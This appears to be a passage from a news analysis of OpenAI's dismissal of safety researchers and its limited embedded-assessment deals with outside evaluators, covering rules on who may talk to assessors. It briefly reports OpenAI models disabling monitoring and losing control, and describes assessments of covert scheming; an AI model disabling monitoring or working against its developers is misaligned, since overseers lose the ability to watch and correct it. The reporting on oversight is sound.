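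Two episodes aren't enough to show that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules to remove critics. It employs many other people who criticise it, and Korbak himself had publicly said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. But if Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI learned in 2024 that its staff disagreed with its security team about when staff could share an edited document, and it had two and a half years to settle the question before it dismissed Balesni.

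### New rules for talking to assessors

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR. It didn't. On October 22 METR and Redwood published a summary of an earlier exercise, in which each had placed a researcher inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. They had found several, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

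| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
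| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms are far from what Altman promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will work at OpenAI for six weeks. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has some protection, because it can take a dispute directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce will also publish which of its requests OpenAI declined.

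OpenAI now has a more definite rule about who may talk to assessors. Under the terms Apollo described, its six assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said none of the four organisations can read the company's Slack. She thought only two of them could really talk to staff.

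This is an improvement for approved employees, since nobody can later claim that the assessor was a stranger, but for everyone else it may be worse than saying nothing on the subject. A product engineer who has watched a tester skip 210 of 300 tests can't tell Apollo without OpenAI finding out who wanted to talk. That engineer may have the most useful information, because the approved experts will often be colleagues of whoever skipped the tests.

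Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that the team ran 12 of 40 planned tests, for example, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the number before publishing this. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They could reveal safety shirking only as a by-product of studying the models.

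Anthropic chose the opposite default. In October it announced a deal to give METR the employee-level access it had promised outside evaluators, and told its employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI lets only approved people share information. Anthropic's rule is better suited to finding skipped tests, because the number of tests a team ran is not an architectural secret, so any employee who knows it may tell METR. The rule also leaves more to each employee's judgement, so Anthropic accepts a greater risk of mistakes.

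OpenAI describes its agreements as a first phase and told NPR that there are no standards yet for such assessments. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The dismissals probably don't explain the agreements' narrow terms, since Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had already seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access.

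### Are OpenAI's staff more afraid?

The researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later told the Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid both to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These accounts all come from the dismissed researchers, who are well placed to hear what colleagues think but have a stake in whether the dismissals frightened people. The colleagues most likely to contact them are also probably the most alarmed.

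Other evidence on whether the dismissals frightened staff is thin. Mowshowitz noted in October that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals, while several former employees had criticised them. Fear would explain that difference, but so would current staff knowing too little to take a side. METR, which has to preserve a working relationship with OpenAI, declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI kept publishing unwelcome findings, including two cases in October in which its models had disabled monitoring. But helping with a report the company has approved does not carry the same risk for an employee as contradicting the company.

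Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the dismissals drew lawmakers' attention, but no official finding about them had followed by early December. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The case centres on incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its models, but it could still force the company to disclose documents about how it treats staff who object.

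The new assessors may provide better evidence sooner. In August, METR described the nine researchers it had spoken to as forthcoming and collaborative, which gives a rough baseline from before the dismissals. Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of its work, so it could report how many approved employees declined to talk and how many other employees asked to talk.
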